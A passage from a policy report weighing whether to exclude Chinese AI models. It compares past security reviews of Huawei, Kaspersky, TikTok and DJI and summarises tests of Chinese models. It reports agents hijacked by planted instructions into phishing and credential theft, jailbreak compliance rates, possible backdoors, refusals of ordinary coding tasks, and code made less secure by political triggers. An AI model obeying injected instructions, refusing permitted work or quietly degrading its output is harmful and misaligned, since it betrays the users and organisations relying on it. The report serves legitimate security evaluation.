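A proven case of a state planting a backdoor in a released model would be the strongest evidence for exclusion. DHS cited no such case in the public order against DeepSeek, though the US government may know of one. When Reese and colleagues discuss insider threats, they mostly describe thefts of trade secrets. Their closest example to sabotage is an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly interfered with a model's training. The alleged victim was ByteDance itself, and their account does not connect the incident to a government.

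These documents report no case of a state planting a backdoor in a model, but that is weak evidence that no state has tried. Researchers miss some of the backdoors they plant themselves, even in models far smaller than Kimi K3. A government that discovered one might also keep it secret to protect its sources.

Finding suspicious behaviour would also not be enough to prove sabotage. An investigator would have to show that the behaviour was deliberate and identify who was responsible, which could be the developer, a single employee or a stranger who had put poisoned text on the internet. The DeepSeek model that wrote less secure code when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing is an example, because an investigator cannot tell from its weights alone whether anyone intended this.

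## What did independent review achieve with Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DJI?

Nobody has yet given an imported AI model the long, close inspection that supporters of review want, but governments have more experience with other foreign technology. Britain examined Huawei's telephone equipment for a decade. The antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese-owned video app TikTok both offered outsiders access to their code, and the US Congress asked for a security review of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones. Governments eventually restricted all four suppliers, though the reviewers' findings were seldom the main reason.

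### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, when its equipment was already in many British networks. The company owned the centre and paid for it under an agreement with the British government. The intelligence agency GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), directed the technical work. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior managers, and staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

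From 2014 an Oversight Board checked that the centre was competent and independent. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members included officials and people from telephone companies. If the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and had no major concerns, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The audit did not cover the centre's technical work, which the NCSC judged separately.

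The reviewers had far more access than outside testers of Chinese AI models have had. They received source code and equipment, and built copies of British operators' networks to test. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It completed 42 in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

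The reviewers found a lot of bad engineering. In 2018 alone they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators, including default passwords and errors that an attacker could use to crash equipment. One 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei cut this to six in a later release, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

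Huawei required its programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory, which check that the data will fit. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 percent of the direct calls to such functions used unsafe versions. The reviewers also found lines that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone reading the rest of the program would have assumed the check was there. The HCSEC Oversight Board suggested some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

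In 2018 the board downgraded its opinion to "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, and it repeated this in 2019 and 2020. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but the board saw no convincing plan. During 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment that users could reach from outside, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. The centre normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as the operators and the NCSC, but it could delay giving Huawei the full details if the flaw was nationally significant, as it did in 2019.

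The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019), but the report contained no such finding. Its judgement covered only the defects that reviewers had found, and they could have missed a carefully hidden backdoor. A spy also doesn't need a backdoor if the equipment has hundreds of accidental flaws, and the board warned that many kinds of attacker could use these.

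### Matching source code to installed software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary that the equipment runs. Huawei's reviewers read the source code, but British networks ran the binaries. A supplier could have shown the reviewers clean source code and installed something else, either deliberately or through carelessness.

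Reviewers can check for this by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the supplier's binary. The two files may differ in harmless ways, such as the date of compilation, so the reviewers have to explain each difference. If no significant differences remain, engineers call this binary equivalence.

Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. By the end of 2017 Huawei had resent every package, and each contained more code than before. The reviewers then found that Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Its engineers used outdated tools, some of which gave different results from the same input, and their build machines still held files from earlier jobs.

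By the 2018 report, the centre had matched only one of four products in a trial, and no operator could use that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that matching was worth continuing until Huawei rebuilt its whole process. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds. Huawei promised to make matching possible for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. However, each match still required a special project, so the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded further progress on matching but no overall improvement in software quality.

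It therefore took about nine years to show that even eight builds matched the source code reviewers had read. A match also proves only that the binary corresponds to that source code, so any flaw in the source is in the binary too.

Every difference between customers' equipment added to the work. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one separately. Huawei said the versions came from one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and could not rely on tests done in other countries.

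### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after years of critical reports, the British government decided to keep using Huawei but excluded it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. Ministers reversed the decision in July. They banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

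In between, the United States had changed its export rules. From May 2020, Huawei's suppliers needed an American licence to make chips that Huawei had designed with American technology, which included nearly all its important ones. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or help create an entire chip industry that didn't use American tools. The NCSC thought creating that industry would normally take decades, and it had no confidence that Huawei could manage a major redesign safely, given the company's record in software engineering.

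The sanctions also affected the reviewers. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the United States had put on its list of restricted companies, so Huawei could no longer legally send the centre some of the equipment and designs it was supposed to examine. The NCSC tried to move HCSEC into a separate company, but concluded that the existing arrangement would not work while the restriction lasted.

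RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says the decision did not result from a new view of China's intentions. The NCSC later said that the sanctions were the reason for removal and that it could still manage the security risk, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. Ministers may have had other reasons, since the Trump administration and many Conservative MPs had been demanding a ban for months. Ministers also went further than the NCSC's technical analysis, which still covered the 5G equipment already in use.

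The Oversight Board had no input into the decision, but the reviewers' work influenced it, because the NCSC would have had less reason to doubt that Huawei could redesign its products if HCSEC had found good engineering.

### What removal cost

In his *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told parliament that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. He attributed up to £1 billion of this to the January limits, up to £500 million to the purchase ban, and the rest to removing installed equipment. These were forecasts, so the final costs may differ.

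Removing a supplier's equipment can also create security problems. Britain had only one other established supplier of fibre broadband equipment, Nokia. The NCSC thought that relying on Nokia alone would be more dangerous than buying from Huawei for a little longer, so it allowed a short transition. It also rejected a quick removal of all Huawei equipment from every network, because operators would have had no time to deal with other cyber threats.

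A 2020 US law set up a programme to pay small telephone companies to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The government approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion but at first provided only $1.9 billion. Companies could claim less than 40 percent of their approved costs until Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

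Shortages of money, labour and parts slowed the work, and many networks still had some of the equipment six years after Congress decided it was dangerous. By mid-June 2026, companies had certified that removal was complete for 53 of the programme's 126 main applications, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others had received extensions to a deadline in May. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, or 30 percent of the estimated total.

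### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after American agencies had to remove its software. It later opened others, including one in Massachusetts. At these centres, government officials and business customers could read the source code, study updates and virus-detection rules, and compile the software to compare it with the version on sale. Kaspersky also moved its processing of North American users' data to Switzerland. Nobody has published evidence that a visitor found a backdoor.

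The Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky's software in June 2024 anyway, almost three years after the Justice Department asked it to investigate. The decision was based on Russian law and the software's deep access to customers' computers, neither of which a review in Zurich could change. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the Russian security service.

Kaspersky proposed changes to its American staffing and operations, along with several technical safeguards. The company later said that it had also offered to let an independent reviewer check its updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, the Commerce Department's formal decision, explains why the department considered the proposals inadequate:

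- Employees in Russia would still have been able to reach the software's technical systems.
- Kaspersky's managers could change its internal rules on data whenever they liked.
- Engineers outside the United States could write vulnerabilities into new code.
- The company could deliberately delay a virus update for chosen customers, leaving them open to attack.
- Without altering any code, staff could tell Russian hackers which computers ran vulnerable software.

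Code review could help with the third problem, but it does little about the last two. A company can still deliver a program with flawless source code late, or misuse the information it receives from a program that works as described. The department put its detailed answers to each proposal in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether a stricter version would have worked.

An earlier episode shows why software's ordinary functions can be a risk. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's antivirus software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky denied helping them and said its program had collected the files because they included hacking tools, which it recognised as malware. If this explanation is right, the software copied American secrets as part of its normal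 operation.

The department's *Final Determination* exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and reports on cyber threats because these only provide information. The department was concerned about the combination of Russian jurisdiction and constant access to customers' machines. Jurisdiction alone did not decide the matter, since Kaspersky supplies the exempted services under the same laws as the products the department excluded.

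### Oracle and TikTok

TikTok proposed a more ambitious arrangement called Project Texas. Its parent company, ByteDance, develops the video recommendation algorithm in China and wrote part of the app's source code. Under the proposal, the American cloud company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect the source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. This would have avoided the problem, seen with Huawei, of matching the inspected code to the installed version, because Oracle would have produced the installed version itself. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project by 2024.

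ByteDance negotiated over these terms with the US government throughout 2021 and 2022, but officials decided that they did not reduce the risk enough. The Department of Justice (2024) made the same argument in court. One of its officials, David Newman, said in a sworn statement that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Microsoft Windows. Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review it all, or about 1.8 million lines a day, and ByteDance would have kept changing the code during that time.

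The government also doubted that it could detect violations. Some data would still have gone to China for business purposes, and American officials would have depended largely on Oracle and TikTok to report problems. They already had reason to distrust ByteDance, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained data about American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. The company described this as staff misconduct, and there was no public evidence that the Chinese government was involved. A source code review would probably have missed it, because the employees misused their access to data.

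Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law that December in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that accepting Project Texas as an alternative would mean overriding the government's risk assessment, and that doing so would be "wholly inappropriate" after dozens of meetings and scores of drafts, as quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation. The judges deferred to officials who had concluded that oversight would be insufficient and that ByteDance would remain too involved, according to Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024), and did not test Oracle's work themselves.

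The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025). It relied on the danger that China could collect data from 170 million American users, and noted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist intelligence work. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, because collecting data is common and TikTok was unusual in its size and its exposure to a foreign adversary. A company that sells a small AI model to American businesses could argue that the ruling does not cover it.

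President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent, ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, and other investors hold the rest. The venture has a mostly American board and controls data protection and content moderation. It licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. ByteDance kept the advertising and online shopping business.

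This settlement changed the ownership but kept much of Project Texas. Oracle still stores the data and checks the software, so the government now relies on a reviewer that owns part of the company it reviews. The 2024 law requires a sale to end any cooperation with the former owner on the recommendation algorithm. Trump declared that the deal met this requirement, but that is a generous reading given the licence.

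### DJI and the audit that nobody published

Several organisations had examined DJI's drones before Congress asked for another review. In 2019 a US government laboratory in Idaho tested a version made for government users and found no data leaking out. In July 2020 two security companies, Synacktiv and GRIMM, reported that one of DJI's Android apps could download and install software without going through Google's app store. DJI said it used this function to stop people from flying with hacked versions of the app. The same function could also let the company put harmful code on a customer's phone.

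Section 1709 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 gave the government one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and a smaller Chinese company, Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If no national-security agency made a determination by December 23, 2025, the FCC had to add the equipment to its Covered List. The FCC does not approve new models of equipment on that list, and a device with a radio cannot legally enter the American market without FCC approval.

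The law did not assign the review to a specific agency or require anyone to take a drone apart. An agency that opposed DJI could therefore get the result it wanted by doing nothing. DJI wrote to five agencies in March 2025, asking them to begin the review and offering to cooperate. None published a technical audit.

On December 22, a day before the deadline, the FCC added to the list DJI's and Autel's equipment, every new foreign-made drone model, and important foreign components. It acted on a determination by a group of agencies that the White House had convened. The group cited the danger of surveillance, data theft and attacks, and the need to build up an American industry, but it did not publish test results for particular drones. Americans may still fly the DJI drones they own, and shops may still sell models that the FCC had already approved.

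The restriction applied to drones from allied countries as well as Chinese ones. In January 2026 the FCC gave exemptions of about a year to models on a Pentagon list of approved drones and to those with enough American content. A French manufacturer could qualify through the Pentagon's list, which involves a security check, but DJI had no similar way to show that its drones were secure.

### Did findings or jurisdiction decide?

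| Supplier | What reviewers could see | What they reported publicly | What mainly decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in Britain | Source code, equipment and copies of real networks | Serious engineering defects, which the NCSC did not attribute to the Chinese state | American sanctions that changed the products and obstructed the review |
| Kaspersky | Source code, updates and detection rules, at the company's centres | No backdoor | Russian jurisdiction combined with deep access to computers |
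| TikTok | Source code and data systems, through Oracle | No sabotage | Chinese jurisdiction, the amount of data and doubts about enforcement |
| DJI | Drones and apps in earlier tests, but no published audit under the 2025 act | Mixed results from the earlier tests | A determination about foreign drones in general |

Reviewers did not publicly report state sabotage in any of the four cases. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because only the Huawei reviewers published detailed findings every year, and even they could match just a few products to their source code.

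Years of review and billions of dollars in spending did not prevent restrictions on these suppliers, which supporters of exclusion can cite as evidence. But the suppliers' home jurisdictions alone do not explain the outcomes. Britain knew in 2010 that Huawei was Chinese and still accepted it, with limits, in January 2020. Kaspersky may still sell training to Americans, and ByteDance still owns nearly a fifth of the American TikTok. Except with DJI, governments seem to have cared most about what a supplier could do through its continuing access and whether anyone could keep checking what it did.

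Independent review achieved the most with Huawei. British operators learned about hundreds of flaws and could protect their networks, and the NCSC forced Huawei to rewrite some of its worst code. HCSEC was useful for managing a supplier that Britain already depended on. The case offers less support for using review to admit a new supplier, because after eight years of work the Oversight Board had less confidence in Huawei than before.

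### How far the comparison applies to AI models

The nearest equivalent to source code for an AI model is the training program together with the data and random numbers used in training. To repeat HCSEC's matching test on Kimi K3, reviewers would have to train the model again and compare the weights. Moonshot has not published the training data, and a new run would be extremely expensive. Even if reviewers had everything they needed, the weights would probably differ, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time. This causes small rounding differences, which grow over a long training run.

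Reviewers of an open-weight model do not need this test. HCSEC needed it because its staff read source code, while the networks ran compiled software. A reviewer of K3 examines the same file that a ministry will run, and can confirm within minutes that the two copies are identical by comparing their hashes. Understanding the file is harder. HCSEC's staff could read a line of code and see that it gave an unsafe function a safe name. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and methods of searching for hidden behaviour remain unreliable.

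Running K3 locally also avoids most of the Commerce Department's concerns about Kaspersky, because Moonshot cannot send a harmful update to the local copy or learn which machines run it. Reviewers would not have to keep up with constant changes either, whereas Oracle would have had to with TikTok. But the ministry has to repair the model itself, whereas British operators could at least demand repairs from Huawei.

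A service that Moonshot hosts has none of these advantages. Even with an American host, the matching problem returns, because a customer cannot compute the hash of a file on someone else's server. Hosts also sometimes compress weights by storing each number less precisely, which saves memory but changes the hash. A reviewer could send the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy and compare the answers. This would expose a different model, but it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger was not among the prompts.

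Sanctions obstructed HCSEC, but they could not stop a review of open weights in the same way, because reviewers can keep the files they already have. Either the United States or China could still restrict future releases. Reviewers should be independent of the supplier in law as well as in practice. HCSEC's staff worked under British direction, but the sanctions applied to them because Huawei owned the centre.

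Governments would find it harder to get a Chinese AI developer to pay for such a centre. Huawei paid because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A company that gives its weights away earns nothing when a ministry downloads them, though it may want approval for its hosted service or for the cloud companies that pay it fees. The work would also need many people, since HCSEC had 39 staff for one supplier at the end of 2019, and the same number for each of the seven leading Chinese developers would be 273. Reviewing AI models might take fewer, because each developer has a small number of main models, while Huawei sold dozens of products in Britain.

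Removing a model should at least avoid the worker shortages and bad weather that delayed American telephone companies, provided an agency knows which of its products contain the model.

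## Do the flaws measured in Chinese models come from their origin, and does local hosting remove them?

No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged a Chinese model, but testers have measured other faults in several. Some obey hidden instructions more often than American models do, one wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and many repeat Beijing's version of events. Supporters of exclusion attribute these faults to the models' origin. If careless engineering causes them instead, American models could have them too and Chinese developers could fix them. A ministry that wants to run a Chinese model on its own machines also needs to know which faults are in the weights.

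### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has published weights. The comparison included no open-weight models from other countries, such as those of the French company Mistral. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to the models a buyer would download.

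CAISI tested for hijacking by running the models as agents in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek agents obeyed instructions to steal login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for American agents. Even the lower rate is too high for many uses. If each attempt is independent, an agent that encounters five such instructions has a 90 percent chance of obeying at least one at DeepSeek's rate and an 18 percent chance at the American rate.

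R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaking is a smaller risk to a ministry than hijacking, because its own staff seldom want instructions for writing malware. The risk would be greater if the ministry used the model in a public chatbot.

### GLM-5.2 and the change by 2026

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026), contain no hijacking or jailbreak results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers both kinds of attack. Z.ai is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.

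The testers started with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to pursue four malicious goals. For each model, they used the attack that had worked best on it in a separate trial. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that creates attacks for a particular model and improves them by trial and error. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This result is less certain because the test covered only one malicious goal. The result on public attacks may also overstate the model's resistance, since Z.ai could have trained it to resist them.

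GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyber-attacks, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models in the same tests, so its result does not show that Chinese developers in general have caught up. But its developer, Z.ai, works under the same laws as DeepSeek, so if Chinese jurisdiction made models easy to hijack, GLM-5.2 should have been easy to hijack too.

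### Chinese models or open-weight models?

Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of product. In its July security tests, CAISI used Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards such as filters. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such safeguards, because someone who hosts them would start without any. This comparison is fair for a ministry choosing between an American service and a Chinese download, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the models' Chinese origin, since an American open-weight model would also come without those safeguards.

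An early test by Cisco, the American network company, did include a large American open-weight model. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that complied with all of them, SecurityWeek reported. Cisco's results show that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was almost as weak, complying with 96 percent, while OpenAI's closed o1 complied with 26 percent. Both open-weight models are now old. The newer gpt-oss may be much more resistant, but CAISI's summary of its DeepSeek evaluation gives only averages for the American group, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own.

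Closed American models have the same kind of weakness to a lesser degree. CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan have since run a competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models.

Chinese testers have also criticised Chinese models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published safety ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated only four below medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chinese officials have their own reason to dislike these weaknesses, because a jailbroken model can also produce text that Chinese law forbids.

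*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, found that several Chinese models are easier to jailbreak in English than in Chinese. This would make sense if developers put most of their safety work into the language that Chinese regulators test. Weak engineering explains the hijacking and jailbreak results better than sabotage does. A saboteur would probably prefer a flaw that criminals and rival spies could not also use, and that testers could not measure so easily.

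### CrowdStrike's study of code for Tibet and Taiwan

Another fault looks more political. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. Within each task, it changed only the description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran every task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 answers per model. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could have affected the results. An AI judge graded the code, and a person who checked 85 of its grades found it 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

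R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when given no description of the customer, and in 27.2 percent when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the baseline (more precisely, 43 percent). The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable ones, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent programs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. And about six of the 120 descriptions would differ from the baseline at the usual 5 percent significance level even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike's broader finding is probably firmer. The company reports significantly less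 secure code for prompts that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and the prompts paired these names with several kinds of customer.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch" because it must be in the model's weights.

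### Why the code got worse

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the results but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave in one narrow way changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, and R1 may have learned to associate names like "Falun Gong" with bad things in general. Mentioning such a name in a prompt would then make R1 write worse code, even for something unrelated like a payment form.

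In an earlier result from the same research, code for the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. This fits a general association with bad groups better than a plot against Beijing's political opponents, which would not obviously include the Islamic State.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, leans towards a more suspicious explanation. FDD (2025) attributes the flaws to "inherent biases" rather than poor training data, on the grounds that the vulnerabilities appeared only after R1 had finished its reasoning. But CrowdStrike described that change for refusals, not for vulnerable code, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone wanted the code to be insecure.

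At least one attempt to repeat the study has failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several approaches, including a prompt about a water-treatment company that promoted Falun Gong. None reproduced the effect. In one experiment, however, the grader judged 85 percent of R1's ordinary code to be vulnerable, which left little room for an increase, and a 43 percent rise would have taken the rate above 100 percent. gersonkroiz also had no security background and had to guess details that CrowdStrike hadn't published, so the failure casts only modest doubt on the original result.

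*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, tested newer models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The testers told each model who the customer was and scanned the code it wrote. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told the customer was a US federal agency, with increases of 5 to 130 percent. Kimi's code stayed about the same, and Claude's did not get worse. The testers found no backdoors.

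This would be more alarming than CrowdStrike's result, since federal agencies are the customers that exclusion should protect. But Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, partly because models refused many tasks. That leaves fewer than eight scored programs for each combination of model and customer, so a 5 percent increase is very weak evidence. Booz Allen also writes that the Chinese models refused tasks directed against China "in all cases" while accepting the same tasks directed against Russia, but the highest refusal rate in its chart is 80 percent.

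The best current explanation is that political training sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks, though nobody has shown how. Flawed code is a problem for its users even if nobody intended the flaws. A ministry whose work involves Tibet or Taiwan should test a Chinese model's code using prompts like those its staff would write, and repeat each test many times, because the effect appears only in averages.

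### Political slant in Chinese and in English

Political slant has a clearer link to China. In its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI asked DeepSeek's models and American models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI published results by language for Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored the model by the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that an answer agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 percent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

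*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study by Pan and Xu (PNAS Nexus, 2026), compared Chinese and Western models on 145 political questions and confirmed that they differ. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent, according to a summary in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less, and they sometimes left out important facts, disputed the question or made things up.

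CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, then tested whether the slant reaches subjects unrelated to China. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development. On politically sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi's answers and about a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's shifted in a similar way. The topic triggered the shift, whether or not the country was friendly to China. Questions about food and geography got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan.

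The table shows how often content about China displaced the real answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

CEIAS asked each question once and used Claude to score the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions, so some of the slant may not come from the models' weights.

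Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service found a similar pattern in DeepSeek. When its staff asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of the answer was China's official talking points, although the question hadn't mentioned China. DeepSeek would not answer whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. The service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* also describes fairly neutral answers about Estonia's independence in 1991 but evasive ones about Estonia's recent disputes with China. The service published examples without counts, so its work cannot show how often this happens.

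Users can't rely on asking in English to avoid the slant. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested on about 30 topics, gave almost identical answers in English, French and Japanese to those they gave in Mandarin. That conflicts with CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, perhaps because the chatbots include filters that the downloaded weights do not.

### Is the slant deepening?

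Remler wrote in Just Security that CAISI had found Chinese models' alignment with the Party "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. He correctly counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025, but only two of them measured that alignment.

| Published | Chinese models tested | Results on political slant |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Four times as many Party narratives as American models |
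| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | None, as it covered only hacking ability |

The published results do not support the claim. Kimi K2 Thinking came out about five months after DeepSeek's R1-0528 and was no more censored in Chinese. CAISI described it as "relatively uncensored" in the three other languages. The CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

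Remler may have been thinking of unpublished government tests. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes an internal memo saying that the State and Commerce Departments have graded Chinese models on how closely their answers in Chinese and English follow Beijing's line. CEIAS's figures for Kimi K2.5 in English also look worse than CAISI's for its predecessor, but the two tests used different questions, scoring and hosts. The slant may be growing, but finding out would require repeating CAISI's test on the 2026 models.

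### How Chinese law produces the slant

Developers train most of the slant into their models deliberately, because the law requires it. Models must uphold "core socialist values", and technical standards set out how to test this. According to CEIAS, a company must prepare a test of 2,000 questions before it offers a model to the Chinese public. The model must handle at least 90 percent of them acceptably, by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the required registration.

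These rules could explain why the slant spreads to Australia and Estonia. A developer that fails the test can't launch its product, but it faces no penalty if a foreigner gets a useless answer about press freedom in Kenya. It is therefore safer for the developer to train a model that reacts too broadly to words like "human rights". The rules may also explain why the slant is usually stronger in Chinese, the language of the public they are meant to protect.

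Researchers have published methods for this training. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes provocative political questions, a second answers them, and a third criticises the answers. The second model has instructions to "always adhere to the Chinese position".

This legal censorship is different from a plan to influence foreigners. The Estonian service argues that Beijing wants to instil its world view in Western societies, and Colville and colleagues report that Chinese officials talk about AI as a tool for foreign propaganda. But the test rules apply within China, and exporting one model is cheaper than making two, so foreign readers would get the slant even without such a plan.

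### Attempts to train the slant away

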